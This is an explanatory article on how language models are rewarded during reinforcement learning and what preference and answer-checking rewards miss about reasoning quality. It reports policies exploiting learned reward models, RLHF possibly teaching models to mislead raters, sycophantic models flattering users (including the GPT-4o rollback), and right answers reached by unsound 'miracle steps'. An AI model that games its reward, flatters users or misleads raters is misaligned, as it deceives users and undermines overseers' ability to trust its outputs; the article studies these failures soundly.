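# What reward models miss about the quality of reasoning, and what other reward signals add

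## How language models are rewarded, and what good reasoning means

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to make its answers useful and correct. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to many prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. This process doesn't directly train the model for any quality that the reward leaves out.

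Current models usually write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. The two most common rewards measure which response people prefer and whether the final answer is right, so neither grades the trace directly.

### Policies, rewards and updates

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens already written, the action as the next token, and the aim of training as a policy with the highest expected total reward.

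*Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook, explains that each update multiplies a direction by a score. The direction is how to change the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) to make a sampled piece of text more likely, and the score measures how good that text was. A positive score makes the text more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Usually the score is an advantage, meaning how much better the response did than average, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy. The update doesn't depend on why a response did well. If a reasoning trace contains a mistake but still earns a positive score, the mistake becomes more likely along with the rest of the trace.

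### A reward learned from preferences

Helpfulness has no answer key, so developers collect comparisons instead. A judge, traditionally a person, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. A preference reward model learns to predict these picks. In the usual construction, which Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes, a language model gets a small extra layer that reads its internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single score, r. (Generative reward models, a newer kind, write out reasons before the verdict.) The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction:

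P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that the judge prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

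The reward model's penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the judge chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if the model scored it 1 point below. Training lowers the average penalty over all comparisons.

A reward model can score a response without assessing the reasoning behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model for its reasoning model R1 on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another language model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that they applied this reward only to the final summary the user sees, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

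### A reward from checking the answer

Answers to mathematics and programming problems can often be checked automatically. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with such a check. A response earns a fixed reward if it passes and 0 otherwise.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of R1, shows how far this approach can go. For math problems, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran the policy's solution against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, covered only format, mainly whether the reasoning was between the designated tags. Guo and colleagues placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They also avoided learned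 reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A pass or a fail still has to become an advantage. R1-Zero used a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

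advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a question, the number DeepSeek used, and 4 are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. On an easier question with 12 right responses, each right response gets only +0.58.

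*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a response the same advantage. A careful derivation and a lucky guess therefore both receive +1.73, as does every sentence in them, including false ones. If all 16 answers are right, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states more generally that a group whose members mostly share one score adds almost nothing to the update. So once a policy answers a question reliably, it learns nothing more about that question from the check, even if half of the traces contain errors.

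A process reward model scores the steps of a trace, either in addition to its result or instead of it. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in different parts of a trace can have different advantages.

### What makes reasoning good

A model might be given this problem: "Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?" A good reasoning trace is "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32". A trace can go wrong in several separate ways, and in most of them the final answer can still be 32.

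Validity means that the steps contain no errors of calculation or logic. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that the steps must agree with one another and with the conclusion. "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 4 = 32" is invalid because it contains two errors, even though they cancel and leave the correct final answer.

A trace is grounded if it uses the facts as the question gives them. If it puts ten eggs in a box when the question gives a different number, it is ungrounded even if its arithmetic is perfect. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish grounding from validity with the example of a step that gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, since those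 imply 1955.

Completeness means each step has what it needs from the question or earlier steps. "36 − 4 = 32" is correct, but a reader who sees it alone may wonder where 36 came from. The nearest category in Lee and Hockenmaier's scheme is coherence, which they concede is partly a matter of taste. For example, one set of annotators counted the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary, and another did not.

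Economy means that the trace has no unnecessary steps, such as reciting the twelve times table when the problem doesn't call for it. The survey's nearest category is utility, or whether a step contributes to the right final answer. The two can differ because some researchers estimate utility as the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, so an unsound step that happens to lead to the right answer would score well.

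A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Unlike the other qualities, calibration cannot be judged from a single trace, because it describes a set of answers.

Readability is whether a person can follow the trace. Valid reasoning that switches between English and Chinese in mid-argument fails here for most readers.

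Faithfulness is the degree to which the written trace reflects what actually produced the answer. If the egg problem was in the training data and the model recalled "32", the arithmetic above it is valid but unfaithful. A trace containing "3 × 12 = 38" would be faithful, though wrong, if the model relied on that step to reach its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that most papers instead use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to grounding and validity.

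### Two attempts at measurement

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReasonEval, which scores mathematical solutions for validity and economy. A language model reads the question and the solution and gives each step three probabilities: that it is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is wrong. A step's validity is the sum of the first two probabilities, and its redundancy is the second. The solution as a whole gets the validity of its worst step and the redundancy of its most redundant one. If ten steps have a validity of 0.95 and one has 0.20, the solution's validity is 0.20, whereas an average would give 0.88 and hide the mistake.

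Xia and colleagues trained the scorer on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They tested it on 159 solutions that all reached the right answer, 83 of which contained an error. The strongest version ranked a sound solution above a flawed one about 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scorer was much worse at detecting redundancy, with every version managing only 63% to 66% on a separate set of 300 solutions. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as redundant. One family of models scored as redundant because it tended to restate the problem before solving it, which a student might welcome.

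Their best-known result concerns false positives, solutions with a correct final answer and an incorrect step. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 31.0% of the problems in a standard set of competition mathematics and an older 70-billion-parameter model solved 18.7%, yet false positives made up almost the same share of their correct solutions, 16.7% and 16.5%. The models differ in both size and base model, and their generation is long out of use, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, the result shows that accuracy can rise a lot without the reasoning behind correct answers improving. The tool is still in use. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval to argue that its method for shortening traces keeps steps valid and cuts redundant ones, though the claim about redundancy rests on the weaker of the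 tool's two scores.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reasoning more broadly, on four dimensions: faithfulness (in the sense of internal consistency), coherence, utility and factuality, which is close to grounding. GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the full response, the correct answer and a rubric, and marks the trace from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The reasoning score is the average of the four marks. The paper filters the traces by scoring only the 10% in which the policy was most confident, judging by the probabilities of its least certain tokens, on the grounds that deployed systems tend to act on confident outputs.

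Two of their traces, both from the same small model and both ending in a correct answer, show what the score adds to an answer check. In one, the model finds the side of an octagon in three short steps, and the trace scores 5 on every dimension. In the other, the model looks for the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. Its first answer is 4 and its second is 12, then it writes that it is confused and repeats the calculation before settling on 12. That trace scores 2 on every dimension. Two models that tied at 63.6% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark were also far apart on the filtered score, by 16.5 points out of 100.

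The four marks may measure fewer than four distinct qualities. Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlate with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, which makes them almost the same measurement, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone reproduces the full ranking nearly perfectly (0.994). Factuality correlates less strongly with the other three, at 0.35 to 0.61. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that highly correlated criteria are not necessarily duplicates, since their definitions still differ. On simple arithmetic, one mistake may well spoil several qualities at once. But the same judge gives all four marks in a single reply, and the rubric penalizes similar faults under two criteria: unjustified leaps under faithfulness and missing connecting logic under coherence. The correlations therefore do not show whether the qualities actually occur together or the judge forms one overall impression.

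The comparison with human annotators doesn't settle the question either. Pathak and colleagues found that annotators came within one point of the judge on 78% of marks, but that is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. Only one person marked each sample, so we can't tell how much people agree with each other. The low marks for the second trace also depend on the debatable choice to penalize a mistake that the model noticed and fixed. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing measures were not built for long traces with hesitation and backtracking, and tend to mark down a wrong step even when the model later corrects it.

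### Three meanings of "human-like"

People who want models to reason more like humans may want any of three things.

In one sense, a reward model is human-like if it prefers a response for the reasons people would give, such as a sounder argument, rather than for its length. Agreeing with people's choices is not enough, since two judges can pick the same response for different reasons.

Good reasoning can also mean that the policy solves problems with the strategies people use. Guo and colleagues deliberately gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, because they hypothesized that human patterns might limit what it could discover.

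The last concerns whether people can follow the text. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers added thousands of examples of conversational, human-style thinking, and a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. That reward made the traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. An early version trained on the examples fell to 59.0% on the AIME problems, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. The finished R1 reached 79.8%, after further stages that changed much else.

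The second and third meanings are easy to confuse, because a trace can sound human without following a human method. Partway through training, R1-Zero began to write "wait" far more often when it rechecked its work, in what its developers call an anthropomorphic tone. This change in wording is poor evidence of whether the computation behind it resembles a person having second thoughts.

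## What a human preference comparison records and what it loses

A preference reward model gets all its information about quality from raters' comparisons. Its reward therefore can't reflect anything a rater overlooks, or notices but can't express by picking one response.

### From one rater to one score

The time a rater has for each comparison can range from seconds to minutes. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), researchers paid annotators $0.05 a sample and expected each sample to take about 20 seconds. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional annotators each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. They could look up facts while they worked.

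In twenty seconds, a rater can see which response is longer, friendlier or better organized, but can't check a derivation of any significant length, and the usual task doesn't require them to try. Practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard, but most lacked the money or time to use them regularly. Some also struggled to stop crowdworkers from using language models when they shouldn't.

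The dataset records the rater's choice as A or B. It doesn't show how strong the preference was, what it was based on, or whether the rater checked anything. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to infer preference strength from how long raters took and how much they agreed, but acknowledges that the times are hard to interpret because raters may skim long texts.

Suppose many raters compare two solutions to a math problem. Answer A is fluent but its reasoning is flawed, and answer B is plainer but sound. Seventy percent of the raters don't check the reasoning and pick A 80% of the time. The other 30% check it and always pick B. A therefore wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.56 / 0.44), or about 0.24, in favor of A.

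Every rater who checked the reasoning chose B, but the fit gives every vote the same weight. A group of careful raters with a slight preference for A would produce the same 0.24. More comparisons from the same mix of raters would only make that estimate more precise. B would score higher than A only if more than 37.5% of the raters checked the reasoning.

Training can magnify the effect of a gap as small as 0.24. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training against a preference reward model. In the paper's formula, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. If β is 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.27. If β is 10, they rise by a factor of 11, so a policy that used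 to write A and B equally often now writes A 92% of the time.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Whether the rater checked the reasoning is one example, and the rater's identity, instructions and condition are others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing whether raters under sustained strain reward different things.

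Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to human preference comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats another response, so it does not reflect how much the choice matters to each person.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose the information is worth +20 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is +3.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted model scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

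Unlimited data wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone. The ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, but failure to check the reasoning helps fluent responses in particular. Whether a reward should follow average value is a separate question, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

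In one experiment, researchers used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness choices, one on the harmlessness choices and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs containing a safe response and a harmful one that a chatbot had given to a jailbreak prompt. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response in 52.4% of pairs and the harmlessness model in 3.7%. The combined model did so in 25.1%, since its data didn't show whether each rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

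Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the pooled data. The method therefore detected the hidden context without labels for it. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

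Disagreement among raters may also make reward models rely more on superficial cues. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious patterns, such as the format of the text. This is plausibly because the opposing preferences about substance cancel out, while both sides mildly prefer neat formatting.

### Length, format and confident wording

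The largest recent measurements of rater bias come from services where people chat with models and vote on pairs of responses. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), responses 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored responses that had richer formatting or took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

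*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that on Chatbot Arena, a similar public site, length had about eight times as much effect on users' votes as headers, the most influential formatting feature. Tone also mattered, with very positive responses beating neutral ones 64% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found similar preferences in 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

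These figures are correlations, and longer responses may win because they are better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at set levels of quality, and the better output was almost always longer, so always picking the longer one would have been right in 99.3% of comparisons. The human annotators picked the better one only 66.9% of the time. They were clearly not just choosing the longer output, and they missed a large difference in quality about a third of the time. Length did not track quality in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compared responses to clinical cases. The preferred responses were longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities most critical to safety.

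The most detailed evidence on confident wording comes from an older paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully marked a subset for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary text, whereas the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good responses come across as more assertive.

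In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowers a response's quality rating. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), probably because a refusal is obvious and a factual error takes work to find.

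The models in these experiments are obsolete, but the human raters took the shortcuts, so the findings may still apply. A bad step in a derivation is usually at least as hard to find as a false statement, so there is little reason to expect raters to catch it more often.

### Agreement with the user

People often reward sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes or feels even when the user is wrong. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say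 that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

People prefer agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied responses from critical to extremely flattering, and found that ratings rose with moderate validation but fell when the flattery became heavy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users were on average most satisfied with an ordinary assistant (4.41), ahead of two deliberately sycophantic ones. A deliberately objective assistant scored only 3.76, and users trusted it less than the ordinary one. A reward based on these ratings would discourage both heavy flattery and blunt correction.

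Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a trained model more sycophantic. Under light training pressure, it does so when agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the mistake scored higher.

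They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. So preference rewards favor the truth on most of these questions but favor agreement on a large minority.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't isolate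 each change's effect.

Before release, the automatic evaluations showed no problems, though none of them tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial, much like the new reward, measured whether people liked the responses, so it was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good.

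ChatGPT has the hidden-context problem on a very large scale. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

### Taste, once the errors are gone

If raters respond to length, tone and obvious errors, it is unclear how much a reward model can learn from them about subtler qualities. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity and style. The researchers kept only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better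 text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart.

Four standard reward models, which output a single score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. Reward models reach about 95% on tests where one response contains an objective fault. Fourteen general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models, which write out reasons before judging, did better, but the paper's headline figure of 81.8% is the English result of the best one. The other two scored between 50% and 63%.

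The exact numbers may be unreliable. One of the four standard models was built for mathematics. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The control for length was also loose, since the chosen English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

Ying and colleagues conclude that preference training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors. Their annotators may instead have had different tastes from the people whose choices trained the models. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) analyzed Chatbot Arena votes on subjective requests and found no single shared preference for a model to learn. Either way, a high score from a standard reward model is weak evidence that a text is well written.

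### When the score rises and quality falls

Even if every rater judged perfectly, a reward model fitted to a finite number of choices would make some mistakes. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Eventually, true quality falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

The classic measurement is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Its experimenters replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, whose score counted as true quality by definition. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized policies against those and tracked both scores. The true score followed a simple curve:

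true score gained = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. On this curve, quality rises to a peak, then falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Larger policies peaked at about the same distance as smaller ones. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy raised the reward model's score at a given distance but produced no measurable gain in true quality.

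Later work found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, and found that correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that where the peak falls must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, and examines how far training should go for a given number of comparisons.

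These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the preferences it is meant to copy. In the 70/30 example, the problem is in the preferences themselves, because the raters collectively favor A, the flawed answer. A reward model could copy those preferences perfectly and still push the policy toward A. Collecting more comparisons reduces copying errors but doesn't change the raters' bias.

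The evidence that RLHF makes models better at fooling their raters is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each response. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems, although the model was no better at either task. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training setup. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. Rewarding what raters approve still creates an incentive to mislead, but we can't tell from these experiments how strong its effect is.

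### How much better comparisons can get

Preferences carry information that an answer key doesn't. When Hosking and colleagues inserted responses that belonged to a different question, raters scored them below the other response more than 97% of the time. This suggests that raters judge relevance well, at least when a response is obviously irrelevant. Raters also mark refusals down heavily. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong.

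More demanding rating tasks seem to reduce some of the biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and for at least four of the features they had to justify their choice in writing. On average these raters slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between feature and choice, though they still liked lists. They chose the flattering version only about half the time. These results can't be attributed to the written justifications alone, because the researchers had also screened the raters, and an exaggerated feature is easier to notice.

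Expertise and clear instructions help too, but people still disagree. The *Cheems* annotators judged each prompt in independent pairs, had to reach 90% agreement and used written guidelines to settle their differences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that verified data with clear guidelines improved its reward models on every benchmark. Yet in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators with a rubric and a reference answer gave the same score out of five only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most about the worst responses and least about the best.

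Style controls adjust the statistical analysis of raters' votes without changing how the votes are collected. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit, so that a model no longer gets credit for a win that its style alone would predict. Similar controls, which also covered loading time, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place in Scale AI's ranking. Style controls can also remove deserved credit because, as Li and colleagues note, a written-out chain of reasoning may make a response both longer and better.

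Researchers can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained theirs on extra pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original model already favored flattery less than people did. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to redirect training pressure toward others. Its list of known reward model biases includes overconfidence, answer position and redundant whitespace.

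Another approach is to test reward models separately on preference and correctness. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues use 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena for the first test and 81,760 responses with verifiable correctness labels for the second. In the 70/30 example, a reward model that preferred answer A would match the majority of human choices, but the model would fail the correctness test if the flaw had led to a wrong final answer.

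## Right answers from wrong reasoning: what answer checking rewards

An answer check detects a mistake in the reasoning only if the mistake changes the final answer. If the answer is still correct, the response is a false positive and earns the full reward.

### Four solutions to one problem

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the egg problem, in which Ann buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4.

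| Solution | Reasoning | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 32 | Sound | 1 | +1 |
| 3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 4 = 32 | Two errors that cancel | 1 | +1 |
| 3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 4 = 31 | A slip at the end | 0 | −1 |
| 3 + 12 = 15, and 15 − 4 = 11 | Wrong operation | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training reinforces the unsound solution as strongly as the sound one. In this group it even favors the false multiplication over the true one. "3 × 12 = 36" appears once with +1 and once with −1, so the two updates roughly cancel, while "3 × 12 = 38" appears only with +1. Over many groups, training should favor the true statement, because it leads to 32 far more often.

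Real training runs produce similar cases. In an example from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book, was on page 60 an hour ago, and the problem is to find how many more hours Jo needs to finish it. The model subtracted the wrong way round and found that Jo had read −30 pages in the last hour. It then dropped the minus sign, divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 and got the right answer, 4 hours.

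A group whose answers are all wrong or all right gives the policy nothing to learn from. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that training therefore stalls on questions the policy never solves. A policy that solves a question 1% of the time will get no right answers in 85% of its groups of 16. When one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, far more than a right answer gets on an easier question. Answer checking thus reinforces rare successes most strongly, and these are probably more often due to luck.

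Training on answer checks can also penalize sound reasoning when the answer key is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong.

### Six kinds of false positive

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how these solutions go wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had reached the right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics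 judged the solutions and refined the list.

Of the 403 right answers in the human-labeled comparison, 152 (38%) were false positives. The paper's classification of the flaws has six categories.

| Kind of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
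| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing several confused steps, then the correct x = 1003 with no derivation |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

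Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Many teachers would deduct one mark for an unstated precondition, the most common flaw, but give no credit for canceling the 6s. The 38% figure therefore depends on a strict standard, close to the one used for written proofs.

One solution contained three of the flaws. The task was to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a complicated equation on the positive integers. After trying and rejecting two pairs, the model wrote that it would try a different approach. It then gave the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it, which was the miracle step. It checked this pair only for n = 1, and its argument that no other pair works contained a calculation error that didn't affect the answer.

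In another solution, a wrong method gave the right answer by coincidence. The problem described a three-step process for moving a point, gave the point's position after six rounds and asked where it had started. The model mistook each step for a full round, so it reversed only two rounds. Two rounds return any point to its starting position, as do six, so the mistake didn't change the answer.

### Where miracle steps come from

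Mang and colleagues suspected that the model can sometimes produce the answer before working it out. To test this, they had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive.

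The probe shows that the model often has some access to the right answer without written reasoning, and that this is more common where miracle steps occur. Mang and colleagues think the most likely source is memorization, meaning that the model saw the problem and its answer in its original training text. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve without written reasoning, since even with it the model solves under 20% of the competition problems per attempt. They also argue that the possible answers are too varied for blind guessing. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

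But a model can do better than blind guessing without having memorized the answer. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810 as well as 675 and 1350. This looks at least as much like rough estimation as recall. A model that had memorized the answer should usually rank it near the top, not just in the first 64. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is a correlation. A better test would repeat the probe on problems written after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have memorized those answers.

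### Stronger and newer models

Mang and colleagues tested whether stronger models make the same mistakes, using 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Four leading models of 2025 answered each question once, and human annotators judged the solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

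These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that are easy to answer correctly by unsound methods. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to assess them. The reported failures were mostly gaps in rigor. In a geometry problem, all four models overlooked the possible orders of four points on a line. In an algebra problem, GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator, and Claude found the correct pair of numbers by trial and then claimed without proof that it was the only one.

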